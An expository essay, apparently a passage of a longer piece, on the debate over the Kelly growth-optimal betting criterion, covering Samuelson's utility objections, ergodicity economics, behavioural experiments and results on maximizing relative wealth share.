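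Samuelson thought his colleague wanted to divide his risks but had mistakenly asked to add to them. A hundred bets of $1 against $2 can lose at most $100, the same as the single bet he refused, with only one chance in 2,300 of losing money overall. Likewise, an insurance company makes its owners safer by spreading the risk of the same ships among more owners, not simply by insuring more ships. An investor who reinvests everything for a hundred rounds is adding risks, even if each stake is a modest fraction of wealth.

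### If utility has a ceiling and a floor

CRRA utility is unbounded in at least one direction. At η = ½ a lucky run can add any amount of utility, and at η = 2 an unlucky one can subtract any amount. If utility has both an upper and a lower limit, an event with a tiny probability can change expected utility only slightly, so Samuelson's rare cases matter little. Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, had long recommended the growth rule to long-term investors, and this argument allowed him to defend it again in *Investment for the Long Run* (Markowitz 2011, first published in 1976).

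The utility function u(w) = w/(w + 100) is zero for someone with nothing, ½ for someone with $100, and close to 1 for someone very rich. A Kelly bettor's wealth eventually passes any level with probability one, so expected utility approaches 1, which no strategy can exceed. For a bettor who starts with $100, expected utility reaches 0.9989 after 1,000 tosses of the 60/40 coin. In this sense Kelly's rule is nearly optimal for an agent whose utility is not logarithmic.

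But the same is true of a gambler who stakes 10%, or any other constant fraction below the break-even point of 38.9%. The 10% stake has a higher expected utility than the Kelly stake, at 0.99996. An agent with this utility function would accept up to about a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing everything in exchange for the improvement. The agent would value 1,000 tosses at the Kelly stake as highly as a certain $91,000, and the same tosses at 10% as highly as a certain $2.8 million. The ratio between these sums grows with the number of tosses.

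Samuelson had concluded in 1971 that no fixed stake is truly optimal if utility is bounded, meaning that it has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth. He also concluded that Kelly's may be the best of the fixed stakes, but that infinitely many nearby ones reach the same utility in the limit. The best strategy usually bets more than Kelly when the investor is poor and less when the investor is rich. In the example, this is because relative risk aversion is 2w/(w + 100), which is close to 0 for someone with almost nothing, 1 (the Kelly value) at $100 and close to 2 for a millionaire.

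Goldman (1974), in *A negative report on the `near optimality' of the max-expected-log policy*, also rejected the near-optimality claim for bounded utilities. Merton and Samuelson (1972), in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*, criticized a shortcut that makes the growth rule look more general than it is. The shortcut treats final wealth as exactly lognormal because the logarithm of wealth closely follows a bell curve after many rounds. This approximation is good for typical results but poor in the tails. For a gambler who bets 38.5% of wealth on each toss of the 60/40 coin, it overstates expected wealth after 1,000 tosses by a factor of about 350.

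Coming close to the ceiling does not single out Kelly's stake, since many others come just as close.

### What Kelly's defenders answer

Samuelson's objections were influential in the investment industry, and in 2011 the fund manager Fidelity asked William Ziemba to explain them. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, calls the objections theoretically correct. He agrees that maximizing the expected logarithm is optimal only for logarithmic utility, and says that Kelly's proponents never claimed otherwise. Thorp had helped to establish this point in a 1972 paper with Whitley, which showed that different risk-averse utility functions lead to different decisions. Ziemba also reports a suggestion that Samuelson was really objecting to a remark by Latané, and that later readers applied the criticism to work that did not contain the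 same error.

Ziemba also accepts that no horizon is long enough to guarantee a good result. He and Donald Hausch ran 1,000 simulations in which investors started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14%.

| Result out of 1,000 runs | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Finished ahead | 870 | 954 |
| Multiplied wealth more than 100 times | 166 | 1 |
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
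| Worst final wealth | $18 | $145 |

The unluckiest Kelly investor lost 98% of the money despite never making a bad bet. To guard against such losses, Ziemba recommends betting less than the full Kelly stake and spreading the money over many independent bets, and so concedes that investors care about more than growth.

Markowitz defended more of the original claim. He thought it an "unobjectionable use of language" to say that the portfolio with the higher growth rate does better in the long run, because it almost surely moves ahead eventually and stays there. He added that this does not mean a particular investor with a finite life and bills to pay should hold it, and Samuelson could have accepted both statements.

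Markowitz's more substantial reply, which Ziemba quotes, is that whether Kelly's rule is optimal depends on what stays fixed as the game gets longer. He agreed that if the investor has a fixed utility function for final wealth, the rule may never come close to the best strategy. If the investor instead has a fixed utility function for the achieved growth rate, the rule becomes optimal in the limit. That rate settles near its expected value, so over a long enough game the strategy with the highest expected growth rate gives the highest utility, whatever the shape of the function.

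However, a person who cares about the average growth rate per bet values money differently depending on the number of bets. Doubling final wealth adds about seven percentage points to the growth rate per bet over 10 bets, but only 0.07 points over 1,000. Some fund managers may think this way, since clients judge them on annual returns. But the price of a house does not depend on how many times the person saving for it rebalanced their portfolio. Samuelson had already called maximizing the expected average compound return arbitrary.

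In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson restated his case with three investors. Tom has η = ½, Dick has logarithmic utility, and Harriet has η = 2. A stock turns each dollar into $4 or $0.25 with equal chance, and cash earns nothing. Tom puts all his wealth in the stock, Dick puts in half, and Harriet puts in two ninths. If Dick persuades Harriet to invest half, she loses the equivalent of a tenth of her wealth in the first round. Tom loses the same proportion if he cuts his investment to half his wealth. Samuelson argued that these losses compound with repetition rather than fade, so after ten rounds Tom and Harriet have each lost the equivalent of 65% of their starting wealth.

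Samuelson thought that Harriet's tastes fit the evidence from Wall Street well, and Ziemba agrees that something like half Kelly is sensible in practice. But Ziemba dismisses Tom's tastes as "definitely over betting", although Tom, like any agent with η = ½, knowingly gives up typical growth.

### Lucky and unlucky histories

In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026) study an investor who picks a strategy once and follows it for a very long time. (This is Larry Samuelson of Yale University, not Paul Samuelson.) They find that a CRRA investor's choice depends on a single frequency of good periods. That frequency is typical only if the investor's utility is logarithmic. It is unusually high if η is below 1 and unusually low if η is above 1.

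Their argument compares how quickly two quantities change. Over T periods, the probability that a share q of them turns out well is roughly e^(−I(q)T), where I(q) measures how atypical that share is. For independent tosses, I(q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the true odds. If wealth grows at rate r(q) in such a history, then for η below 1 the history contributes about

e^([(1−η)r(q) − I(q)]T)

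to expected utility. As T grows, the share with the largest exponent overwhelms all others. A lucky history is rarer than a typical one, but the extra growth more than makes up for this. For η above 1, the same comparison applies to disutility and picks out a history of bad luck. As η approaches 1 from either side, any departure from the typical share becomes too costly in probability to matter, and Kelly's answer returns.

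For the 60/40 coin, the deciding share of heads is 69% for an agent with η = ½ and 55% for one with η = 2. Kelly's formula for an even-money bet, twice the chance of winning minus one, turns these shares into stakes of 38.5% and 10.1%, the same stakes derived earlier. Eden and colleagues prove more generally that every CRRA investor's best portfolio is the Kelly portfolio for some distorted set of odds. The investor knows the true odds but acts like a Kelly bettor who is too optimistic or too pessimistic. In 1,000 tosses, the chance of getting the optimistic agent's 69% heads is about one in a billion.

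Information is therefore worth surprisingly little to CRRA investors. If the horizon is long enough, such an investor would refuse to give up even a small fixed fraction of growth per period for a perfect forecast of how many periods will turn out well. The forecast would help in most histories, but the investor has already chosen the best action for the one kind of history that dominates the expected utility calculation.

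Real people might both hope for great wealth and dread ruin. Eden and colleagues give an example with the utility function u(w) = w − 1/w, where w is final wealth as a multiple of starting wealth. The function is nearly risk-neutral for large fortunes, but it falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. In each period a stock returns 1.10 times the money invested with probability 95% and 0.20 times with probability 5%, while cash always returns 0.97.

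An investor who is risk-neutral at every level of wealth puts everything in the stock, whose expected return factor is 0.95 × 1.10 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 1.055. Over 100 periods this multiplies expected wealth by about 211, and the typical investor ends with 2.7 times the starting sum. But the expected value of 1/w, where w is wealth, grows faster, by a factor of 0.95/1.10 + 0.05/0.20 = 1.114 a period, and reaches about 47,000. For the investor who dreads ruin, whose utility is −1/w, holding only stock has an expected utility of roughly −47,000. Holding only cash almost certainly looks worse in hindsight, but its expected utility is −21.

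Her best constant share of stock over a long horizon is about 87%, slightly more than the Kelly share of 82%. At 87%, expected wealth and the expected value of 1/w both grow by about 4.4% a period. With any more stock, the expected value of 1/w would grow faster than expected wealth. An economist who watched many such investors would almost never see one close to ruin. The economist might take them for risk-neutral, based on how they behave when wealthy, and be puzzled that they hold any cash.

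She can do better by splitting her money into two accounts at the start and never moving any between them. One account holds only stock, and the other holds 51% stock, the share that suits a CRRA investor with η = 2. With half the money in each, her expected utility after 100 periods is above 100, because the first account gives her a chance of a fortune and the second protects her from ruin.

Eden and colleagues strengthen Paul Samuelson's objection, but they are uneasy about its implications. The choice depends on histories that almost never happen, so neither the investor nor an observer can check their probabilities against experience. Both must rely on a model of how returns arise, and a small error in the model could change the probability of an extreme history many times over. The investor's preferences about extreme wealth and extreme poverty are equally hard to observe. Eden and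 colleagues suggest that applying expected utility to very long horizons may stretch the theory "beyond plausibility", and they leave open whether maximizing expected utility is rational over such horizons. If it is not, Samuelson's objection loses one of its premises, but a growth maximizer would still need an argument that people with different tastes ought to follow Kelly.

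## The claim that growth should be maximized whatever one's tastes

The physicist Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory thinks he has an argument that makes the investor's tastes irrelevant. With Murray Gell-Mann, Alexander Adamou and others, he developed an approach called ergodicity economics. Its premise is that a person lives through only one history, so what matters is how their wealth grows over time, not its average over all the histories that might have happened. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) argues that many puzzles in economics disappear once economists check whether the average over time equals the average over possible histories.

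### One coin, two averages

A quantity is ergodic if its average across many copies of a system equals its average over a long time in a single copy. For example, the average speed of all the molecules in a sealed container of gas at one moment equals the average speed of one molecule over a long enough time.

Wealth is often not ergodic. Peters and Adamou's *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018, revised September 2026) gives the example of a gambler who repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads raises the gambler's wealth by 50%, and tails lowers it by 40%. As with the doubling-or-halving coin, the average across gamblers differs from the average over time. Average wealth across many gamblers grows by 5% a toss, but a single gambler who tosses one head and one tail has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money, a loss of about 5% a toss. After 100 tosses, $100 has an expected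 value of about $13,150, but the median gambler has 52 cents and only 14% of gamblers are ahead.

The logarithm of wealth doesn't have this problem, because each toss changes it by ln 1.5 or ln 0.6 however rich the gambler is. The average change per toss is −0.053, whether taken over many gamblers or over one gambler's long run of tosses.

### From the averages to a rule

Peters and Adamou turn this into a decision rule. Under this rule, someone choosing between two ways their wealth could develop should pick the one for which the probability of ending up richer than under the other approaches one as time passes. When wealth compounds, that is the option with the higher growth rate, so the rule is the same as Kelly's.

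To cover other cases, they look for a function v of wealth x whose changes are ergodic. The long-run average change in v then equals its expected change, so the agent can maximize the expected change. The calculation is the same as maximizing expected utility with v as the utility function, except that v depends on how wealth moves and not on what the agent likes. If b(x) is the size of the random swings at wealth x, then

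v′(x) = β/b(x), where β is a constant.

If the swings are the same number of dollars at every level of wealth, v is linear and the agent should be risk-neutral in wealth. If they are proportional to wealth, v is the logarithm. If they grow as x^η, v is the CRRA utility function with that η. (The average trend of wealth has to fit as well, and for some processes no suitable v exists.)

On this view, economists have mistaken differences in circumstances for differences in personality. A worker with wages and no savings sees wealth change by roughly fixed amounts, while an investor sees it change by percentages, so the two should treat risk differently. Samuelson's Tom, Dick and Harriet all face the same stock, so all three should invest half their wealth in it, as Dick does. Harriet's risk aversion (η = 2) would maximize growth only if swings in wealth grew with the square of wealth.

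### Where the preference enters

Peters wrote in 2019 that he does not "harvest the average psychological consequences of the actions of my multiverse clones". Doctor, Wakker and Wang reply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020) that expected utility doesn't require him to. Expected utility is a score for ranking options before anyone knows the outcome. Someone packing for a trip likewise considers both rain and sunshine, though only one will happen.

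Expected utility also applies to gambles that play out over time, though the economist Matt Ford finds that much of this literature mistakenly limits it to single moments. A hundred tosses of Peters's coin, for example, make up one gamble with 101 possible results, one for each number of heads, and an agent can rank that gamble like any other.

A gambler can be sure of getting the long-run average only by tossing the coin forever, so it is as unattainable as the average over possible worlds. Someone who stops after 100 tosses and is among the lucky 14% does end up richer.

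Peters and Adamou describe growth maximization as simply wanting to be richer, in cases where waiting makes the outcome more certain. But time reduces uncertainty only about the growth rate. After 100 tosses of the coin, the standard deviation of the average growth rate is 4.6 percentage points a toss, and after 10,000 tosses it is 0.46. Uncertainty about wealth grows over the same period. One standard deviation of good luck multiplies wealth by about 98 after 100 tosses, and by nearly 10^20 after 10,000. Someone who cares about how much money they can spend therefore faces more risk as the game goes on, and still needs an attitude to that risk.

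Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, call ergodicity economics traditional growth optimization "with a new metaphysical justification" and argue that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. In their *Reply* (2023), Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and nine colleagues, including Peters, took Ford and Kay to be saying that ergodicity economics works only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They objected that uncertainty is large in the cases their model covers. They are right about that, as the coin shows. But if wealth remains very uncertain, people can reasonably disagree about how much uncertainty to accept, and the growth-maximizing rule assumes one answer.

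Peters and Adamou also argue that expected utility theory fails by its own standard, with the slogan "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". They write that such an agent is certain to lose utility over time unless its utility function is v. This is true of a risk-neutral gambler who keeps accepting the 50/40 coin, but not of a gambler with η = 2, who refuses that coin and stakes 10.1% of wealth on each toss of the 60/40 coin. That gambler's wealth and utility both rise in the long run with probability one, though more slowly than a Kelly bettor's.

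The 50/40 coin is a poor test of the theory. Every CRRA agent with η of ½ or more turns it down, so refusing it doesn't show that an agent wants to maximize growth. The bet also looks worse than it is because the gambler must stake everything or nothing. A gambler who could choose the stake would maximize growth by betting a quarter of their wealth, which would then grow by about 0.6% a toss.

In *Expected Growth Criterion*, Lawson (2022) works out which axioms an agent's preferences must satisfy for the agent to count as maximizing growth over time. This approach is more neutral, since it treats growth maximization as one set of preferences among others.

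Peters and Adamou also argue that agents who maximize growth will accumulate more than others and "come to dominate their environment". This may help explain who ends up rich, but it is a reason to maximize growth only for someone who wants to dominate or at least cares about being ahead of others.

### A single toss

Suppose someone with $100,000 can toss a coin once, to win $50,000 or lose $40,000. To apply the growth rule, they have to imagine repeating the toss. If each toss would add 50% to their wealth or take away 40%, long-run growth is negative and they should refuse. If each toss would instead win $50,000 or lose $40,000, the average gain is $5,000 a toss and they should accept. Both descriptions fit a single toss equally well.

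Peters and Adamou accept that an individual may value the same gamble differently when its "mode of repetition" changes. This is reasonable for repeated gambles, since different modes lead to different amounts of final wealth. That reason doesn't apply to a gamble that happens only once.

Maximizing long-run growth doesn't determine whether to accept the toss, even if, as a defender could argue, the toss is one event in a lifetime of compounding. If the person invests whatever they have in the same way afterward, accepting makes them permanently 50% richer or 40% poorer than they would otherwise have been. Their chance of being ahead stays at one half however long they wait, and their long-run growth rate is the same whether they win, lose or decline. Someone who declines because a 40% loss outweighs a 50% gain is relying on logarithmic utility or something like it.

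Doctor and colleagues show that growth rates can mislead even when wealth compounds. Their example starts with $10,000 and lasts three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving a small fraction of a cent at the end. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with probability 99.99%, and otherwise divides it by 10^200,000. B has a 99.97% chance of finishing with $10 million, but A has the higher expected growth rate because B's rare loss is so large on a logarithmic scale.

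Over tens of thousands of rounds, A would typically come out ahead, although by then both processes would have left almost nothing. Over three rounds, B will almost certainly leave you richer, even though its growth rate is lower. The example also counts against logarithmic utility, which ranks A above B for the same reason.

### Other people's coins

Peters and Adamou do allow averages across people when those people pool their money. If two gamblers toss separate 50/40 coins and split their combined wealth equally after every toss, their long-run loss falls from about 5% a toss to 0.2%. With only three gamblers, it becomes a gain of about 1.6%.

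But people can care about others without pooling anything. Suppose a charity could offer the coin to a million strangers, who would each toss their own 20 times and never share. Their total wealth would almost certainly grow to about 2.65 times what it was, while three quarters of them would end up poorer. Both results would happen in the same history, so whether the charity has reason to offer the coin depends on whether it cares more about total wealth or about poverty.

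If one toss decided the result for all million strangers, their total would behave like a single gambler's wealth. Steiner, Robson and Larry Samuelson prove a general version of this contrast in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*. They show that maximizing growth is equivalent to a standard problem of maximizing utility when risks are independent across people, and to choosing the growth-optimal portfolio when everyone shares the same risks. So even someone who wants to maximize growth must first specify whose growth they mean.

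### Spending and saving

People also accumulate money to spend it. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) describes an investor who lives through youth, middle age and retirement. In each period the investor earns an income, decides how much to spend, and divides any savings between a safe asset and a risky one. Toda says that a competent doctoral student in economics could solve this problem given the investor's utility function, but that ergodicity economics has no answer. An investor who only maximized growth would never spend anything. Doctor and colleagues similarly object that families want to spend more while they are raising children and to avoid large temporary drops in income.

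Toda's charge of pseudoscience goes further than the evidence supports. It rests on the claim that the theory makes no testable predictions, but Toda also uses the theory to predict that investors will put the Kelly stake in the risky asset. Peters and Adamou use it to predict that people's apparent utility functions should change when the dynamics of their wealth change.

### The Copenhagen experiment

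Neuroscientists in Copenhagen led by Oliver Hulme tested this second prediction. Peters did not help design or run the experiment. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) reports on 18 people who each spent two days gambling in a brain scanner. Every participant started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. They first watched a series of images and had to learn the fixed effect each one had on their money. On one day the images added or subtracted up to 428 kroner, and on the other they multiplied the money by factors from about a half to about two.

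The participants then made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles. Each gamble gave one of two images with equal probability. The researchers hid the results. At the end of each day, they picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied them to the participant's money. Nobody had told the participants that the two days would differ.

| | Additive day | Multiplicative day |
|---|---|---|
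| η that maximizes growth | 0 | 1 |
| Most likely η, from all choices | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Share choosing the logarithmic option when the two theories disagree | 49% | 72% |

Estimated risk aversion rose by an average of 1.0, the increase the theory predicts. In a 2019 preprint, Meder and colleagues also reported that every participant was closer to the growth-maximizing pattern than to having the same η on both days. This is strong evidence against the simplest textbook model, in which each person has one fixed CRRA curve.

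The last row of the table covers the 25 choices a day on which a risk-neutral gambler and a logarithmic one would disagree. On the additive day, participants should have favored the risk-neutral option, but they split almost evenly.

Doctor and colleagues argue that the analysis treats each choice as if it paid out separately, though participants received only a final sum. They suggest that people were more cautious on the multiplicative day because compounding is harder to work out and people dislike unclear odds. They also point out that psychologists and economists have known for decades that people violate expected utility, so another violation does not show that people maximize growth instead.

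The payout for a day could not exceed 2,000 kroner, which raises a further difficulty. Someone with 100,000 kroner in the bank who wanted their total wealth to grow as fast as possible would have been close to risk-neutral on both days, because logarithmic utility is nearly a straight line over such a small range. The predicted η of 1 applies only if participants treated the money in the game as all they had. They may have done so, but that rule of thumb would not have maximized the growth of their actual wealth.

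Later experiments used other designs. *The Brussels experiment* offered pairs of gambles with equal expected payouts, so a growth maximizer would be indifferent between them under additive dynamics but not under multiplicative ones. According to *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity in timed and non-timed respondents* (2022), time pressure changed people's choices only in the multiplicative case.

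In *Are risk preferences optimal?*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues planned a randomized trial as a closer follow-up to the Copenhagen experiment. It would estimate each person's risk aversion separately under the two dynamics. They published the trial in July 2026 under a title that states their conclusion, *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*. Hulme and Peters are both among the five authors, so it is not an independent replication.

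Even if everyone in Copenhagen had bet exactly as a Kelly bettor would, that would only show how people bet, and Harriet could still reasonably ask why she should bet that way.

### Sixty-one players and a 60/40 coin

The participants in Copenhagen chose between ready-made gambles and never decided how much to stake. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, let 61 people choose their own stakes. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. Each received $25 and had 30 minutes to bet on a simulated coin, which the instructions said would land heads 60% of the time. They could bet any amount they had on either side and would keep what they finished with, up to a limit of $250, an amount they would learn only if they came close to it.

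By the end, 28% of the players had gone bust, which Haghani and Dewey define as having less than $2, and a third had less than they started with. Only 21% reached the limit, counting anyone who finished with at least $200. Simulations showed that a player who staked a constant 10% to 20% on heads would have had a 95% chance of reaching it. The average bet was within that range, at 15% of the player's money, but individual players swung between very small and very large bets. Eighteen players staked everything on a single toss, and some of those bets were on tails. Forty-one players bet on tails at least once, and those who bet on tails most often tended to do so after a run of heads, as if tails were due.

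These results are little help in deciding whether Kelly or Samuelson was right, because the limit on winnings brings their advice close together. Without a limit, a risk-neutral player should stake everything on every toss. A risk-neutral player who expects a limit of around $250 should bet modestly, because the expected payout is almost $240, far more than from going all-in. Betting on tails is a mistake for anyone who wants more money, whatever their attitude to risk. The game shows that people with financial training can waste a large advantage even when they know the odds.

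Only five of the players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of those at most doubled their money. Haghani and Dewey found no mention of it in the syllabi they checked at five leading American business schools, and they wonder whether Samuelson's criticism explains the omission. But students could also have learned from Samuelson's theory to stake a modest, steady fraction of their money on heads; his Harriet would have staked about 10%.

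## Winning a share of the total rather than an amount

Samuelson's investors all valued an amount of money. Some goals depend instead on how much an agent has compared with everyone else. Someone bidding for the only house on a lake needs more money than the other bidders, and it makes no difference if everyone's wealth doubles overnight. For such goals the relevant quantity is the agent's share,

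s = w/(w + v),

where w is the agent's wealth and v is the combined wealth of everyone else.

A share can't exceed one, so an enormous jackpot is worth hardly more than a large one. The all-in gambler on the 60/40 coin has only a 0.6^n chance of having any money left after n tosses, so their expected share is at most 0.6^n. Their expected wealth still rises because the jackpot, unlike a share, has no upper limit and grows faster than its probability shrinks.

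Share also depends on v, so the stake that maximizes an agent's expected share depends on what other people bet on and whether their bets win when the agent's do.

### The Kelly investor as the standard of comparison

In *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (1988), Bell and Cover compared two investors who start with equal wealth and can make the same investments. They proved that if one follows Kelly's rule, the other's wealth divided by the Kelly investor's has an expected value of at most one. This is true after any number of rounds and for any strategy the other investor uses.

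The 60/40 coin gives an easy check. The Kelly investor stakes 20%, so a toss multiplies that investor's wealth by 1.2 or 0.8. If a rival stakes a fraction f on the same toss, the expected ratio is

0.6 · (1 + f)/1.2 + 0.4 · (1 − f)/0.8 = 0.5(1 + f) + 0.5(1 − f) = 1.

The stake cancels out, so the expected ratio is exactly one whatever the rival bets, even for a rival who puts everything on tails and has a 40% chance of ending up with 2.5 times as much as the Kelly investor. The expected ratio falls below one only when a restriction prevents the Kelly investor from making the bet the rule would otherwise choose. For example, if the coin landed heads 40% of the time and nobody could bet on tails, the Kelly investor would bet nothing, and a rival who staked a fraction f of their wealth on heads would have an expected ratio of 1 − 0.2f.

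Suppose the ratio R of some strategy's final wealth to the Kelly investor's had an expected value above one. The Kelly investor could then move a fraction ε of wealth into that strategy, which would multiply the Kelly investor's final wealth by 1 + ε(R − 1). For small ε, the expected logarithm of that factor is close to ε(E[R] − 1), which is positive. But the Kelly investor already has the highest possible expected logarithm of final wealth, so no such strategy exists. The argument works only if the Kelly investor can make the same bets as the rival. If only the rival could bet on the coin and the Kelly investor had to hold cash, staking everything would give the rival an expected ratio of 1.2.

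When neither investor follows Kelly, each can have an expected wealth ratio above one against the other. If one person stakes 10% on the coin and another stakes 30% on the same toss, the expected ratio of either person's wealth to the other's is about 1.02. Samuelson had complained that comparing strategies in pairs could produce circular rankings. Bell and Cover suggest that their theorem partly answers this objection, because no rival has an expected ratio above one against Kelly's strategy.

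Suppose an agent has a share s, and its wealth grows R times as much as everyone else's. Its new share is sR/(sR + 1 − s). This share increases more and more slowly as R rises, so a rise in R adds less to it than an equal fall takes away. Against Kelly investors, R averages at most one, so the agent's expected share can't exceed s. Any variation in R lowers the expected share, so the agent can keep it at s only by matching the Kelly investors' results.

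Here the coin is a common bet, so everyone who takes it wins or loses together. Suppose two investors have $1 each, and one stakes everything while the other stakes 20%. The all-in investor has the higher expected wealth, $1.20 against $1.04. After heads, the all-in investor has $2 to the other's $1.20, or 62.5% of the total, and after tails has nothing. Their expected share is therefore 0.6 × 62.5%, or 37.5%. The table shows the same calculation for other stakes, always against a Kelly investor who starts with equal wealth.

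| Rival's stake | Expected wealth after one toss | Expected share after one toss | Expected share after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.02 | 49.9% | 39.6% |
| 20% (Kelly) | $1.04 | 50% | 50% |
| 38.5% | $1.08 | 49.5% | 23.5% |
| 100% | $1.20 | 37.5% | below 0.6^100 |

A stake of 38.5% is best for an agent with η = ½ that cares about amounts. Over one toss, this stake barely reduces the agent's share, but over 100 tosses it reduces that share by more than half.

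Some contests reward finishing ahead by any margin, however small. Kelly's rule alone does badly in a short contest like this, because a rival who stakes slightly more than Kelly's 20% has a 60% chance of being ahead after the first toss. *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (Bell and Cover 2011, first published in 1980) solves this game by adding a fair gamble. Before investing, the Kelly investor swaps each dollar for a random sum equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $2. The rival then finishes ahead only if this sum is smaller than R, the ratio of the rival's final wealth to what the Kelly investor would have had without the swap. The chance of that is at most R/2. Since R averages at most one, the rival's overall chance of finishing ahead is at most one half.

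Their 1988 paper extends the solution to any payoff that never falls as the ratio of the two fortunes rises. The players may first need to take a fair gamble, whose form depends on the contest, and then both invest by Kelly's rule. When the payoff is expected share, they need no gamble. An investor who follows Kelly from an equal start has an expected share of at least one half against any opponent, even if the players can watch each other's progress and change their plans.

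Suppose an agent needs a majority and has 40% of the total, while a Kelly investor has the other 60%. Copying the Kelly investor keeps the agent at 40% forever. If it stakes slightly more than 80% of its money on the coin, it has a 60% chance of holding a majority after one toss. No strategy can give it more than a two-thirds chance of holding a majority at any given time, because its money would have to grow by more than 1.5 times the Kelly investor's growth factor, and the expected ratio of their growth factors is at most one. The case for Kelly's rule here is that it protects expected share, which is of little use to an agent that needs a majority.

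### Replies to rivals who don't follow Kelly

Kelly's rule guarantees an expected share against every opponent, but other stakes can win a larger expected share against an opponent who is making mistakes. In *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018) studied an investor who knows a rival's fixed stake and wants the highest expected share. They borrowed the approach from population genetics, where the frequency of a gene variant is also a share of a total.

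If the rival stakes the Kelly fraction, the investor's best reply is to do the same, so two investors who each want to maximize their share have no reason to change once both follow Kelly. If the rival's stake differs slightly from the Kelly fraction, the best reply depends on which of them is richer. The table shows the best stake on one toss of the 60/40 coin.

| Investor's current share | Rival stakes 10% | Rival stakes 20% | Rival stakes 30% |
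|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35.2% | 20% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 20.1% | 20% | 20.1% |
| 80% | 16.3% | 20% | 23.8% |

An investor richer than the rival deviates from Kelly in the same direction as the rival, and a poorer one deviates in the opposite direction. For an investor with a small share, s is close to w/v, so a dollar adds more share when the rival is poor. A rival who stakes 30% is poorest after tails, so the small investor cuts its stake to have more money after tails. An investor with a large share is in danger mainly when the rival does well, so it raises its stake to do well on heads too. Lo and colleagues prove that in every case the investor should stay closer to Kelly than a rival who errs on the same side.

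The rule about rich and poor investors holds only against rivals whose stakes are close to the Kelly stake. Against a rival who stakes everything, the best reply is to stake almost everything, whoever is richer. If the coin lands tails, the few cents held back are the only money left, and so 100% of the total. With equal starting wealth, a 99% stake gives an expected share of 69.9% after one toss, compared with 62.5% for the Kelly stake.

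### Why a long horizon doesn't bring the best stake back to Kelly

Over an infinite horizon, the share of the investor with the higher typical growth rate tends to one, as the theorems about almost-sure outgrowth suggest. The expected share also tends to one, because a share can't exceed one and so can't have the rare giant outcomes that pull expected wealth away from typical wealth. Many strategies besides Kelly can achieve this. Against a rival who always stakes 10%, an investor with any constant stake between 10% and about 29.7% has a higher typical growth rate, so their share tends to one.

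Lo and colleagues show that the best stake for a very long but finite game need not be close to Kelly's. Their example uses a stock that doubles or halves with equal chance, for which the Kelly stake is half of wealth. They calculated the best constant stakes against rivals with different stakes, for horizons of up to 101 periods, and found that these best stakes did not converge to one half.

Suppose the rival always stakes 10% on the 60/40 coin. After thousands of tosses, an investor who stakes either 15% or 20% would own nearly all the wealth in nearly every history. The two stakes give different expected shares because of rare histories with many more tails than usual. In those histories, an investor who stakes 20% can fall far behind the rival, while one who stakes 15% stays closer.

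When the rival has become small, its share is close to v/w. On each toss, the expected value of v/w changes by the factor

0.6 · 1.1/(1 + f) + 0.4 · 0.9/(1 − f),

which is smallest when f is about 15.0%. As the game gets longer, the best constant stake approaches this figure, about halfway between the rival's stake and Kelly's. With equal starting wealth and 5,000 tosses, the Kelly investor's expected share falls short of the whole by about 0.03%. The shortfall at a 15% stake is about a hundredth of that.

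For most purposes, an investor who expects 99.97% of the total has no reason to worry about Kelly's rule, because the difference would matter only to someone who wanted the remaining 0.03%. Still, a long horizon brings expected share close to its maximum without identifying a single best stake, as also happened with the bounded utility functions in Markowitz's argument.

### Common and private bets

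The results so far rely on everyone betting on the same toss. A private bet, whose result is independent of what happens to others, gives different advice. Suppose an agent with share s can stake a fraction f of its wealth on a 60/40 coin of its own while everyone else's wealth stays fixed. Its share becomes s(1 + f)/(1 + sf) after heads and s(1 − f)/(1 − sf) after tails. The best stake below 100% satisfies

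0.6/(1 + sf)² = 0.4/(1 − sf)²,

which gives sf = 0.101. The agent should stake the smaller of 100% and 0.101/s.

The agent would like to bet 10.1% of everyone's combined wealth. If it has less than that, it stakes all it has. It stakes 40% of its own wealth if it holds a quarter of the total, 20.2% if it holds half, and 12.6% if it holds four fifths. An agent that starts with 1% of the total and treats each bet as its last would stake everything each time until it had won four in a row. It has a 13% chance of winning all four, which would bring its share to 13.9%.

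When v is fixed, an agent that is risk-neutral in its share s has a relative risk aversion in wealth of η = 2s. It is almost risk-neutral in wealth when its share is tiny, behaves much like a Kelly bettor when it owns half of everything, and has an η close to 2 when it owns nearly all. Its attitude to a given gamble therefore changes as its share grows, even though its goal stays the same.

An agent with 1% of the total should stake 20% of its wealth on a common coin if everyone else does the same, but it should stake everything on a coin it has to itself. A large loss on the common coin comes when other people have lost too, which makes each dollar worth a larger share of the total. With a private coin, other people's wealth is the same whether the agent wins or loses. If only one agent bets on a common coin, it works like a private coin for that agent.

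Suppose a million gamblers each stake everything on a separate coin every round, and another million each stake the Kelly fraction on separate coins. After 20 rounds, only about 37 of the all-in gamblers have any money left, but each has about a million times the starting sum, and together they own roughly 95% of the total. After 40 rounds, the chance that any all-in gambler still has money is only about 1 in 750, so the Kelly gamblers almost certainly own everything.

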